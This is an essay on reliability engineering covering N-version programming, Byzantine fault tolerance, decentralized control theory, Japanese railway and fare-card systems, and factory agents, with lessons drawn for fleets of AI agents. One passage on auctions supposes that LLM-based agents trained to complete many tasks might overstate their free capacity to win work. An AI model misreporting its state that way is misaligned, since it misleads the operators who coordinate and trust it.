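John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this hope in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar echoes whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already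 gone through several million tests.

Six versions never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

The students had misunderstood the same things. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one considered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that tests may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

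Voting still helped considerably. In a later paper, they reported average failure rates of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three, about a 17-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, the improvement calculated from the published counts would have been more than 600-fold. An engineer who relied on the independence formula would therefore have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

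#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They blamed its "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and called its six-page specification too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment at UCLA, six teams had worked from a 64-page specification under stricter rules. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

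In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. In their programs, apparently unrelated faults in different places often caused failures on the same input, and failures that coincide weaken a vote even when the faults are different. The UCLA team had not tested statistically whether failures were independent, and its long specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

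The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a vote fails only if a majority of versions give the same wrong answer, because otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. Which view is right depends on the application. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. This is a safe response for a railway, but many aircraft controls have to keep working.

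Knight and Leveson have the better case on the narrow question of independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the group used development methods close to those at UCLA. Voting among three versions again reduced the failure rate, this time from 0.006 to 0.0002. The critics may still be right that a stricter process makes shared failures rarer, but they had not shown it with a controlled comparison.

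The original paper acknowledges that its experiment used only one small program and that the result might not extend to others. It concludes that users of N-version programming should not calculate reliability as if the versions failed independently, not that the technique is useless.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible test could justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates required of the most critical systems. Critical aircraft systems, for example, are allowed to fail at most about once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

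LLMs have largely removed the old objection to N-version programming, which was its cost. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program from one specification. Experiments on the models themselves are needed to find out whether versions from different LLMs fail more independently than the students' versions did.

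### Faulty parts that send conflicting messages

Two working replicas can outvote a faulty third only if every receiver sees the same three results. An arbitrary, or Byzantine, fault can break this condition because the faulty part keeps running but may send anything, including different false messages to different receivers.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), described the problem as a story about an army. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The lieutenants can talk to each other through messengers. A solution must meet two conditions:

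- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant reports having received "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the first must obey the loyal commander and attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders, the first lieutenant gets exactly the same messages, and so must still attack. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant, who received "retreat", must retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

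More generally, a solution that tolerates f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. If a method worked for 3f generals, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f of them, since one traitor among the three would control at most f parts. But no method works for three generals when one is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues show that the same bound applies even if the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

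Four generals can withstand one traitor among them. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of its three values. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two correct values and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they end up with the same three values and make the same choice. When there is no majority, they retreat, a default value like those on the railway.

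The number of messages this protection requires rises steeply with the number of traitors. Withstanding one traitor takes four generals and 9 messages per order. Withstanding two takes seven generals and 156 messages, and withstanding three takes ten generals and 3,609 messages.

A data field makes some of this unnecessary, because a sender that broadcasts one message to everyone cannot easily tell each receiver something different. But a faulty subsystem could broadcast two contradictory messages, and the receivers will disagree if some of them miss one. The method of Lamport and colleagues also assumes that a receiver knows who sent each message and can detect a missing one. A fixed broadcast cycle lets receivers detect missing messages, but a content code alone identifies only a message's subject, not its sender.

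#### What signatures change

The bound applies to messages that a traitor can alter when passing them on. If generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors. With three generals, a lieutenant who received a signed "attack" cannot claim that the commander said "retreat". If the commander sends a signed "attack" to one lieutenant and a signed "retreat" to the other, the lieutenants show each other their copies, see that the commander is a traitor and both retreat.

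Digital signatures take little computation, so a company that runs AI agents could have them sign every message. But a signature only proves where a message came from. An agent that has misread an invoice will still sign the message containing its mistake, and an attacker who has taken over an agent and its key can sign false messages.

#### Agreement on a wrong answer

Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. Because a bad plan is hard to define formally, they relied on each general reporting an honest opinion and on a majority vote. A few traitors can then change the decision only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan can be called bad.

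This argument assumes that the loyal generals' opinions are reasonably reliable, but in the theorem, "loyal" means only that a general follows the procedure correctly. If four agents check an invoice and a skilful forgery deceives all of them, they can follow the procedure perfectly, report honestly, and still agree unanimously to pay it.

The bound limits the number of faulty parties, regardless of why they are faulty. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, it allows for up to 333 with arbitrary faults. But if all 1,000 run on the same LLM, an input that misleads that LLM can make the number of faulty agents jump from zero to 1,000.

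### What local information misses

Under the locality condition, each subsystem acts only on the information around it. Suppose a company has 100 agents that look up customer records in the same database. The database can handle 500 requests a minute, and each agent is limited to 10. When all the agents reach their limit at once, the database receives 1,000 requests a minute and fails. An inspector who checked the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong, because none of them exceeded its limit.

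The company could lower each agent's limit to 5 requests a minute. This works for 100 agents, but one more raises the possible total to 505, and online expansion lets engineers add an agent without notifying the others. A fixed limit also wastes capacity. If only 20 agents are busy, they can use at most 100 of the 500 requests.

Another solution is to make the total load visible to everyone. Mori and Shiibashi describe data centres in which each subsystem broadcasts the difference between the computing resources it needs and those it has. Each subsystem uses these messages to estimate the total load and decide for itself whether to help process requests. But this information is always slightly out of date. If 100 agents all learn that the database has room for 200 more requests and each sends another 10, they send 1,000 in total. Mori and Shiibashi acknowledge a trade-off between responding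 quickly and staying stable, and use feedback to correct the errors.

The database could also reject requests beyond 500 a minute. It is best placed to do so because it receives every request. But this would make it a small central authority, and the limit works only if agents wait after a rejection instead of retrying immediately.

#### Fixed modes

Control theorists have worked out which problems local controllers cannot solve. *On the stabilization of decentralized control systems* (Wang and Davison, 1973) studied systems with several controllers, each of which receives only some of the measurements. A system's modes are the patterns in which its state grows, dies away or oscillates by itself, and the paper introduced the term "fixed modes" for those that such controllers cannot change.

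The overloaded database can serve as a small example. Suppose it has a backlog of 100 requests, and because impatient agents repeat their requests, the backlog grows by 10% every minute. If x is the backlog and u is the change that the agents make by withdrawing or adding requests, then

x(next minute) = 1.1 · x(now) + u

The agents control u but cannot see the backlog x, and the monitoring program that sees x cannot change u. No rule that either follows can make u respond to the backlog, so the growth of 10% a minute is a fixed mode. After ten minutes, about 260 requests are waiting.

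A central controller with access to both could solve the problem by withdrawing 60% of the backlog every minute (u = −0.6 · x), which would halve the backlog every minute. The same happens if the monitoring program broadcasts x and the agents apply this rule themselves. The mode was fixed only because the agents that could act on the backlog did not receive information about it.

Alavian and Rotkowitz explain the two parts of the general theorem in *Stabilizing Decentralized Systems with Arbitrary Information Structure* (2014). First, if simple controllers, which react only to the current measurement, cannot change a mode, then controllers with memory cannot change it either. Such a mode is called fixed. Second, controllers with memory can move all the other modes as close as the designer likes to any chosen behaviour. Local controllers can therefore stabilize a system if and only if all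 its fixed modes die away by themselves. In this paper and an earlier one, Alavian and Rotkowitz supplied difficult steps that Wang and Davison had left out of the proof. They also extended the result to cases in which controllers share some measurements but not others.

The theorem applies to linear systems with linear controllers whose rules do not change over time. Nonlinear or time-varying controllers can sometimes change a mode that is fixed for linear ones. They cannot do so in the database example, because the agents there receive no information about the backlog. AI agents are not linear controllers, so a company cannot calculate the fixed modes of its fleet. It can still check, for each danger it knows about, that whoever can detect the danger can also act on it or reach somebody who can.

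The founders of ADS knew that dividing a system could make it uncontrollable. In 1984, Mori and colleagues derived the conditions for autonomous controllability in linear systems, and recommended dividing a system so that its subsystems are only weakly coupled. A railway line divides fairly naturally into stations. The 100 agents may have separate tasks and instructions, but the database couples each agent to all the others.

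## The operating record in railways and factories

Engineers have enlarged the traffic control system of Tokyo's railways since 1993 while the trains keep running. It is the best documented ADS in daily use. Others run ticket gates and steel mills, and a German car maker tried a related design in which software agents bargain over the next job. These records are good evidence that people can extend and renew such a system while it runs, but much weaker evidence that it can work without a centre, because the railway and the ticket system have always had one.

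### One line at a time

Ihara and Funabashi date the first use of an ADS on a railway to the mid-1980s, when Japanese cities were building new subways, and write that almost all subways later adopted the design. Introducing it on Tokyo's commuter lines was harder because they were already running at high density. When the railway company JR East began operating in 1987, it had few computers to control them. Yoshida, Akutsu and colleagues (2014) report in *Full Upgrade of ATOS to Improve Safety and Reliability of Railway Services* that on about 92% of the lines, operators and station staff worked the signals by hand and coordinated by telephone.

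The replacement was ATOS, the Autonomous Decentralized Transport Operation Control System. It began operating at its first station in July 1993 and on its first complete line, the Chuo Line, in December 1996. The Yamanote and Keihin-Tohoku lines followed in July 1998 and part of the Sobu Line in May 1999. By the mid-2000s ATOS contained more than 2,200 computers, and by 2014 it covered 20 lines totaling about 1,270 km. *Autonomous Control Technique for Gradual Systems Expansion* (Sato, Yasukochi and Furuta, 2017) gives the number of lines as 22. Hitachi's *ATOS* lists 24 sections, about 205 linked stations, and about 392 stations with passenger information.

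More than three years passed between the first station and the first line because JR East built the system station by station. *東京圏輸送管理システム（ATOS）の展開と更新*, by the JR East engineer 伊藤 (Itō), describes the steps. Engineers first put a computer in a single station, where it worked alone and set routes from a timetable entered for that station. Once every station on the line had a computer, they added the network and the line's central equipment, and the station computers switched to the central timetable. They then began on the next line without disturbing the lines already in service.

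This met the strict 1984 condition for autonomous controllability. It also gave a station automatic route setting well before its line was complete.

Some lines, such as the Saikyo Line, had an older central control system. Once a new station computer took over a station, the old centre could no longer control it. The engineers therefore installed the new interlocking, the safety device that prevents conflicting routes, but kept the new computer's automatic control switched off. An adapter passed the old centre's commands to the interlocking, which handled them like routes set by hand. When the whole line was ready, the engineers disconnected the old centre and let the station computers take over.

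Mori and Shiibashi report that inherited, test and new parts of ATOS ran side by side, and that JR East expected to replace some early parts before the whole system was finished. The lines came into service one after another, and passengers used them throughout. This long expansion is the most reliable part of the record because it does not depend on which measure someone chose.

This does not prove that only an ADS could have grown this way. COMTRAC, the central system of the Shinkansen, also took on a new line in 1975, three years after it started. Ihara and Funabashi maintain that COMTRAC's structure made it very difficult to extend and replace, but they do not report what the work cost or how long it took for either system.

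### What the centre does

As in the 1981 design, each station computer uses its own timetable to request routes from the interlocking, which operates the points and signals. The central system tracks all the trains on the line, and control room staff use it to change the timetable when something goes wrong.

If a local train is ten minutes late and an express is close behind it, the station computer cannot work out which should go first, because the answer depends on platforms and connections further along the line. A dispatcher decides and enters the change, and the station computers carry it out. Yoshida and colleagues write that dispatchers rely on many years of experience when they consider the order of trains, the allocation of platforms and the splitting or joining of trains.

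The interlocking and signals are separate from this process, so a dispatcher's mistake can delay trains but should not make them collide. On the Saikyo Line, the separate safety system is now ATACS, a radio-based train control system that JR East introduced there in November 2017, according to Railway Gazette. An earlier ATACS installation on 18 km of the Senseki Line had recorded 99.99999% availability by September 2016, with one ten-second radio interruption. That figure does not cover ATOS, which had large outages in 2007, 2008 and 2011.

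With ATOS, JR East also brought the people who make decisions together in one place, while spreading the computers along the line. In 1987, the staff of each station had operated their own signals. Hitachi's case study of the Chuo Line describes the transfer of operations from the stations to a centralized control room as a major change.

Dividing the system by line left gaps in what dispatchers could see. The Shonan-Shinjuku Line uses tracks controlled by several groups of dispatchers. If one of its trains was late at Omiya, north of Tokyo, the Tokaido Line dispatcher could not see on screen how the delay would affect traffic at Ofuna, to the south. Staff had to pass on information about delays themselves, partly on paper.

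These through trains had coupled lines that the original design treated as separate, much as a shared database couples agents with separate tasks. JR East and Hitachi responded by giving the centre a new server that predicts the timetables of several lines together, including delays that spread from one to another. Every dispatcher can see the predictions.

### Fifteen years of additions

伊藤 describes the problems caused by continuous growth more openly than most authors on the subject. After about 14 years of service on the Chuo Line, repeated hardware additions and software changes had made ATOS very large and complicated. Faults had become more common, engineers more often overlooked something that a change affected, and changes had become more expensive.

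Developers had added functions to the dispatchers' screens to suit each new line, and many of these functions did nearly the same thing. JR East planned to remove mainly those that accounted for 1% or less of recorded use, which would cut the number of functions by about a third. The track displays used some 500 screen layouts, and engineers had to edit the affected ones even for a change as small as closing a level crossing. Online expansion makes it easy to add a module, but someone still has to understand and maintain all the modules that accumulate.

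Redundancy had also hidden faults. The ATOS network had an active half and a standby half, and a fault in the standby could go unnoticed until the active half failed. 伊藤 acknowledges that several network failures had seriously disrupted trains, and that the worry remained even after JR East added many fault detectors. The local links from the network to the central and station equipment had no duplicate, so a single break could cut off communication.

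The replacement network has two independent routes and uses both at once, so both are tested in normal operation. Many older computers were too weak to manage two routes, so Hitachi gave that job to the network equipment and left the computers unchanged. The equipment adds a header to each message, sends the message over both routes and removes the header at the other end.

JR East also centralized some functions again, while keeping the ADS principle. 伊藤 explains that the original developers had spread part of the processing over many machines only because of the technical constraints of the time. For example, about 900 information terminals used separate servers for individual lines or stations, which the renewal merges. On the Chuo Line, two servers replaced dispatching software spread across five workstations.

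#### A switchover in one night

Replacing the Chuo Line's central system was delicate because the engineers could work on it only between the last train at night and the first in the morning. Yoshida and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The engineers laid the new network beside the old one and installed the new central system.
2. They connected each station to the new network and tested the connection.
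3. They ran both central systems in parallel. The old one kept control, while a gateway passed its data to the new one so that they could check the new system's behaviour.
4. After rehearsals, they moved all the stations to the new system in a single night.

The work was finished in March 2014. Most of it followed the ADS pattern of testing with live data, but the last step was an ordinary changeover of a whole line at once. That changeover relied on a few hours when no trains ran. A business whose AI agents work around the clock would have to schedule such a pause.

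#### How much ATOS improved

According to Hitachi's case study, ATOS took 40 minutes off the time the Chuo Line needs to recover from a disrupted timetable. Yoshida and colleagues write that the 2014 upgrade shortened recovery again, but they give no figures.

The 40-minute figure comes from a comparison with the Chuo Line before ATOS. JR East's network was then mostly under manual control, so a centralized computer system might have brought a similar gain. A fair test would compare two similar lines, one with an ADS and one with a modern central system, but nobody appears to have published such a test. COMTRAC is the closest comparison. Its operator replaced the hardware in 1988 but kept the central design, which suggests that a central system could be good enough for a busy railway. But COMTRAC controls the Shinkansen, which has its own tracks and far fewer junctions than the Tokyo network,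 so the two systems had different tasks.

The people who report on ATOS have a stake in it. The 2014 article has seven authors, all of whom worked for JR East or Hitachi. Ihara and Funabashi worked for Hitachi, and Mori spent 23 years there before he became a professor. They know the system better than any outsider could, and their dates and descriptions are probably accurate. Their general claims that it is reliable deserve less weight than 伊藤's account of its faults, which JR East had no obvious reason to exaggerate, except perhaps to justify the cost of the renewal.

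### Ticket gates that settle their accounts later

JR East introduced the Suica fare card in November 2001. Mori and Shiibashi write that by 2009 the card worked at 647 stations and the system handled nearly 20 million transactions a day. The system has three levels: the gates and ticket machines, a server in each station, and one central server.

The designers allowed a gate 0.2 seconds per card, because some passengers hold the card near the reader for no longer than that. In that time the gate must detect the card, check that it is genuine, read it, decide whether to let the passenger through, write the new data and verify them. It therefore decides from its own data and the card's, without querying a server. The gates exchange data with the station server hourly, and the station servers exchange data with the centre daily.

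Calculating the fare takes most of the time. Japanese fares depend on distance, so there are about as many fares as pairs of stations, and many passengers also have a commuter pass that covers part of their trip. The designers divided the calculation between the entrance and the exit. Suppose a passenger has a pass for the stretch from J to K and travels from A to B, both outside that stretch. The gate at A finds that J is the nearest station on the pass and writes the fare from A to J on the card, say 150 yen. The gate at B calculates the fare from K to B, say 140 yen, and charges the lower of the 290 yen total and the direct fare from A to B.

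The card carries the first gate's result to the second, so Mori and Shiibashi treat passengers' cards as a separate data field. In their simulations, with ten gates at each station, dividing the calculation saved time once the network had more than 43 stations.

#### Temporary and definite records

A passenger can pull a Suica card away after it has stored the new data but before the gate receives the final signal confirming this. With the older magnetic tickets, the gate held the ticket and could stay shut. If a Suica gate stayed shut whenever a signal went missing, the crowd behind could become dangerous, so the gate opens and the system corrects the record afterwards.

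Mori and Shiibashi illustrate this with a card that holds 1,000 yen:

| Record | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The passenger enters at station A. The gate writes a possible fare of 130 yen and receives the final signal. | Definite |
| 15 | The passenger leaves at station B. The card stores the new data, but the gate misses the signal. | Temporary |
| 16 | The passenger later enters at station C, and the gate receives the signal. | Definite |

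The central server now has record 15 between two definite ones. If the three are consistent, it marks record 15 as definite. For example, if the trip cost 130 yen, the card should have arrived at C with 870 yen. Without this procedure, the system might have put the card on its list of invalid cards even though the passenger had paid.

Gates and station servers can also match records before they reach the centre. A gate can hold a temporary record for a while in case the matching record arrives there. It sends unmatched records to the station server, which compares records from all the gates in the station and sends any still unmatched to the centre. Each extra layer reduces the number of records that any one computer has to process, but it also spreads the records across more computers, so two matching records are less likely to be on the same one.

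In Mori and Shiibashi's simulation, the expected time to recover a record was 30.96 minutes with two layers, 28.43 with three and 28.44 with four, so a third layer saved about 8% and a fourth saved nothing. Another run in the same paper gave 33.82 minutes for two layers and 29.72 for three. A third layer helped in both runs, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The simulation assumed a particular spread of travel times and held records for an hour at most, whereas the Suica system ran its reconciliation three times a day. The simulation is useful for choosing the number of layers but does not measure how quickly Suica corrects its records.

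Acting first and reconciling later works for fares because each error is small and the passenger's next trip usually supplies the missing evidence. If the passenger never uses the card again, the record stays temporary and JR East loses little. An office agent that pays a forged invoice can lose far more, and later transactions may not reveal the mistake.

### Steel mills and an open network

Steel mills suited ADSs because they run continuously and their engineers constantly revise the software to improve quality and cut costs. *A Structured Data-field Architecture for On-line Transition of Information & Control Systems* (Sameshima, Kawano and colleagues, 2003) describes a steel production system that engineers built in phases over 11 months and kept modifying afterwards. The system covered welding, inspection and transport lines. Controllers ran the machines, while a server sent them the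 production schedule and collected their results.

The established online test fed live data to a new program. When engineers at the mill added a controller, they also needed to test whether the old program that collected production results could handle its messages. The old program might have mixed test messages into the real production records, so Sameshima and colleagues gave it a second input and output module for those messages. This module could read the stored records but not change them.

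Another difficulty was changing two linked programs together. Suppose program B sends its results to program C, and engineers have written new versions of both. If they replace B first, the old C may misread the new messages. The solution was to put a version number on each message. The old and new programs stay installed side by side, and a version 2 message starts only the new C, so the new C takes over automatically once the new B does.

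The engineers also needed a tool to work out which programs depended on which, because the system broadcast data without addresses. The tool did this by collecting each computer's list of inputs and outputs. When something went wrong, the engineers could trace where the bad data might have come from and which programs might have received it.

The work took 37% less development effort and about 33% less testing and adjustment effort than a conventional system of similar size. This is one of the few numerical comparisons in the literature on ADSs, and it concerns a single project. Sameshima and colleagues, most of whom worked for Hitachi, do not describe the conventional system or explain how they matched the two. They report that dozens of systems already used the method.

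When ADS-net, the network protocol used in such plants, became public, a Japanese industry body called the Manufacturing Science and Technology Center published the specifications free on its website. Ogawa and colleagues write that ADS-net then spread as a platform for open systems, but they do not say how many companies other than Hitachi built equipment for it.

Published counts of the faults these systems survived are rare. Ihara and Funabashi give one for a communication computer on the Japanese lunar probe Hiten, launched in January 1990. The computer combined three ordinary microprocessors with a voting method and an ADS design. Cosmic rays caused 665 errors in its memory over three years, but it kept working. These conditions favoured voting, because cosmic rays strike at random and rarely corrupt the same data in several places at once.

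### Machines that bid for work

Manufacturing researchers developed a similar idea independently of Hitachi, using software agents that each represented one machine or product and negotiated with the others. These agents were programs with fixed rules and predated LLM-based agents by decades.

*Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000) describes the best-known example, a production line for cylinder heads at the car maker DaimlerChrysler. At least two machines can perform each step, and parallel conveyors let a workpiece pass a machine that is busy or broken. Every workpiece, machine and conveyor switch has its own agent.

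When a workpiece finishes a step, its software agent invites bids for the next ones. Each suitable machine with room replies with the number of workpieces it already has and the steps it could perform. The agent chooses the machine with the fewest workpieces and breaks ties by choosing the one that offers the most steps. If a machine breaks down, its queue stops shrinking, so new work goes to other machines without a central scheduler.

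A machine's count includes finished workpieces that have no next machine yet. Suppose a machine's limit is six workpieces. If two are waiting for it and four finished ones are stuck because the machines after it are full, it stops bidding. Soon the machines before it fill up too, and the backlog spreads up the line until the loading station feeds in fewer new parts. Each machine uses only local information, yet the whole line adjusts to its bottleneck before the conveyors jam. The 100 agents that overloaded a shared database had no similar mechanism to slow them down when the database fell behind.

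The rule can cause a deadlock. Two full machines may each have a finished workpiece that only the other can process next, so neither accepts anything. To prevent this, a full machine still bids but adds a warning. A workpiece accepts such a bid only if it has no better one and the move goes against the main direction of production. The receiving machine may then temporarily exceed its limit.

Bussmann and Schild prove that these rules prevent deadlocks. They also prove that if workpieces can enter each loop in the line at only one point, the total number of workpieces stays within the combined limit, even when one machine exceeds its own. They can prove both results because every agent follows a short list of exact rules.

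In a simulation of 36 machines over 63 hours, the line processed 70.54 workpieces an hour, or 99.7% of the theoretical maximum of 70.73. DaimlerChrysler then built a smaller version beside an existing line at its plant in Stuttgart-Untertürkheim. Bussmann and Schild, who both worked for the company, report that performance tests there confirmed the simulations, but they do not publish the measurements.

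They also chose the simplest kind of auction. They considered more elaborate auctions, which give bidders a reason to be honest, unnecessary because a single authority had designed all the agents. This argument is sound for fixed programs, since a machine agent reports its queue exactly as its programmers intended. It is weaker for agents that run on an LLM. If training has rewarded them for completing many tasks, they might overstate their free capacity to win more work, even though one company runs them all.

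### Why factories adopted agents slowly

The cylinder-head line ran for about five years, until production of that part ended. DaimlerChrysler did not build a second one because it had to pay for the flexible conveyors up front but would benefit only if its products later changed a great deal. In practice, a line rarely made more than two or three main variants at a time, and simpler loading equipment raised productivity about as much for less money.

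Leitão and Karnouskos note in *A Survey on Factors That Impact Industrial Agent Acceptance* that agents need immediate investment but usually pay off much later, when a plant has to adapt. Connecting software agents to physical machines was also expensive, because engineers generally had to do it case by case, and existing agent standards did not meet many industrial requirements.

Leitão and Karnouskos surveyed 118 people about industrial agents. Among managers, 83% considered the agents promising, but 61% also thought their usefulness still had to be proved in practice. Only 55% of engineers and developers considered the technology mature enough for production, compared with 72% of managers. 89% of managers expected the costs of maintenance and long-term support to affect acceptance. Half of the respondents worked at universities, and Leitão and Karnouskos recruited respondents largely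 through a committee, conferences and mailing lists devoted to agents, so plant managers in general would probably have been more sceptical.

Some factories used agents to advise people instead. ProVis.Agent, developed by a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, monitored the Mercedes C-Class assembly lines and worked out how to reach the day's target after a disruption. Manufacturing Management's *Agent-based system drives Mercedes C Class production* reports that the system could suggest that the control room postpone a break, move workers or change the order of the cars. ATOS divides the work similarly, with software tracking the details and people in a control room deciding what to change.

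Industrial agents based on LLMs and similar models have moved further in this direction. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues screened 2,341 publications for *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) and analysed the 88 that fitted their criteria. Three quarters of these described prototypes or early trials, and only eight (9.1%) offered evidence close to actual deployment. Most of the systems assisted users, monitored equipment or optimized processes. Fewer handled planning and scheduling, the traditional work of factory agents.

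Henkel and colleagues compared these systems with an earlier review of 145 publications on conventional industrial agents and digital twins. The share of the newer systems that could interact with people was 37 percentage points higher than among the conventional agents, and the share that could deal with uncertainty was 35 points higher. The share that could negotiate with each other was 39 points lower. The comparison is rough because the two reviews selected their publications differently, but it suggests that the newer agents have rarely been used for the kind of coordination that ran the cylinder-head line.

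The most frequently reported problems included invented facts, unstable output, slow responses and poor performance in situations the system was not built for. The older systems largely avoided the first two because their parts ran fixed programs. A station computer that sets the right route for a given train and timetable today should do the same tomorrow, so a successful test with live data is good evidence of how it will behave later. The same test is weaker evidence for an agent that may respond differently to the same input. JR East and Hitachi have agreed to a joint trial of AI agents in ATOS, according to Hitachi's *AI活用のフロントランナー 【協創編】*, so they will be able to compare the two kinds of software within one railway system.

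## Large failures in systems built from autonomous parts

JR East built ATOS so that a fault in one device would not disturb the whole system. On 4 February 1998, a communication unit at Saruhashi station on the Chuo Line broke down and sent invalid data into the ATOS network. Every station between Tokyo and Kofu lost control of its signals, and the railway cancelled 291 trains and delayed 258. In August 1999, a unit at Fujino station failed in the same way. Dispatchers could not enter timetable changes, and JR East cancelled another 142 trains.

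*輸送管理、信号・列車制御システムの発展および課題について*, by the JR East engineer 川崎 (Kawasaki), lists both cases among the company's major system failures. The unit at Saruhashi kept transmitting, which makes this an arbitrary fault, and its data travelled over a network that every station shared. If the unit had stopped transmitting instead, the design should have kept the trouble local. 川崎 does not explain why the receiving computers failed to reject the data.

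In other large failures, identical parts failed together, operators stopped a system because they could no longer see its state, or signals announcing a recovery spread the original fault. Local autonomy prevented none of these failures, but it sometimes made recovery easier.

### Ticket gates that would not start

Early on 12 October 2007, 4,378 ticket gates at railway stations around Tokyo did not start when staff switched them on. The failure affected 16 operators and 662 stations, according to *鉄道をめぐる最近のトピックス*, a summary by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). About 1,300 of the gates belonged to the Suica system and the rest to PASMO, a fare card used by other railways in the region.

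Every morning, a central server sends the gates data that include the numbers of invalid cards. A module in each gate, which also reads cards and calculates fares, stores the data as the gate starts up. The module made by Nippon Signal had a bug in the part that stores the data. That morning, the bug disrupted storage, and the gates could not finish starting.

These gates could handle passengers without querying a server. But all the Nippon Signal gates ran the same program and received their data at about the same time, so having ten of them made a station no safer than having one.

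Staff noticed the failure at once because the gates were visibly not working. At 5 a.m. JR East and the PASMO council set up a joint emergency headquarters. Staff disconnected some gates from the server and started them without the new data. They left other gates open and let passengers travel free. Reuters' *Breakdown gives Tokyo commuters free ride to work* reported that the companies did this to avoid dangerous crowding. By 11 a.m. staff had dealt with every station, but the failure had affected about 2.6 million people. Technicians began installing a corrected program the next day and finished on 16 October.

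Cutting off the server worked because a gate could do most of its job alone. Without the latest list, a gate might accept a card it should have refused, but this does little harm in one morning. The designers could have built in this remedy by making each gate fall back on yesterday's list when today's fails to load, just as a platform display on the railway defaults to its previous value. The fallback would have to run outside the faulty program, or the same bug could disable it too.

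Having several manufacturers limited the damage. Toshiba and Omron also supplied gates to the two card systems, but only Nippon Signal's failed. The incident gives some practical support for N-version programming, because separately written programs handled the same kind of data and only one failed. Having several manufacturers helped passengers only at stations that had gates from more than one of them.

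JR East's *Suica システムの管理体制を強化します* (February 2007) announced a control room to monitor Suica around the clock. The company explained that any failure would affect more people because passengers would soon be able to use the card on most railways and buses in the region. The control room opened seven months before the gates failed. Its staff could collect information and organise repairs, but monitoring could not remove a bug already present in thousands of gates.

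JR East's technology chief, 澤本 (Sawamoto), made a similar point about trains in a published conversation, *ITによる鉄道システムのイノベーションについて考える* (澤本 and 松本, 2014). He said that every new connection between lines widens the area a disruption can reach. His example was an accident near Tsuchiura, north-east of Tokyo, that delays trains in Yokohama, to the south. He added that JR East must never let this happen.

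### Trains stopped by a missing display

JR East's Shinkansen lines use a control system called COSMOS, which replaced COMTRAC there in 1995. Dispatchers change the timetable at the centre, COSMOS sends the changes to the stations, and equipment at each station sets the routes. The dispatchers rely on a forecast timetable, which shows how delays and their own changes will affect later trains.

On 28 September 2008, a hard disk failed in the computer that set routes at the Shinkansen depot in Tokyo. The software that should have switched to a duplicate computer was also defective. JR East lost control of the signals on the busy stretch between Ueno and Omiya and halted three whole lines from about 8 a.m. until noon. Two trains stopped between stations, and their passengers had to walk to Tabata station, according to JR East's *東北新幹線 上野駅～大宮駅間信号システム障害の原因について* (2008).

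On 17 January 2011, dispatchers stopped all five lines although the stations may never have lost control of their trains. JR East's *２０１１年１月１５日及び１月１７日に発生した新幹線輸送障害について* (2011) gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00 | Points fail to move at Shin-Shirakawa station |
| 7:43 | Points fail to move at Fukushima station |
| From about 8:00 | Dispatchers enter changes to hold 24 trains at stations, so that none has to stop between stations |
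| 8:23 | The forecast timetable disappears, and dispatchers stop every train |
| 8:52 | The forecast returns |
| 9:15 | Staff confirm that COSMOS is controlling the stations properly |
| 9:30 | Three trains start as a test |
| 9:38 | All lines resume |

The forecast disappeared because of a limit in the software. Once a minute, COSMOS checked for places where the timetable needed correcting, such as two trains due on the same platform track. It could list up to 600 of them, and above that number it displayed no forecast.

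Holding a single train could create many corrections. If a dispatcher holds a train on track 1 of a station, it conflicts with every later train due on that track for the rest of the day. Moving the held train to track 2 removes all these conflicts at once, so the number of corrections can rise and fall sharply within minutes.

An upgrade in May 2008 had made the limit easier to reach by extending the forecast from the next four hours to the whole day. Suppose a train uses track 1 every half hour. A train held there from 8 a.m. conflicts with 8 later trains in a four-hour forecast, but with 32 in a forecast that runs until midnight. If dispatchers hold 24 trains, the old forecast produces 192 conflicts and the new one 768. The longer forecast was a sensible improvement and caused no trouble in normal service.

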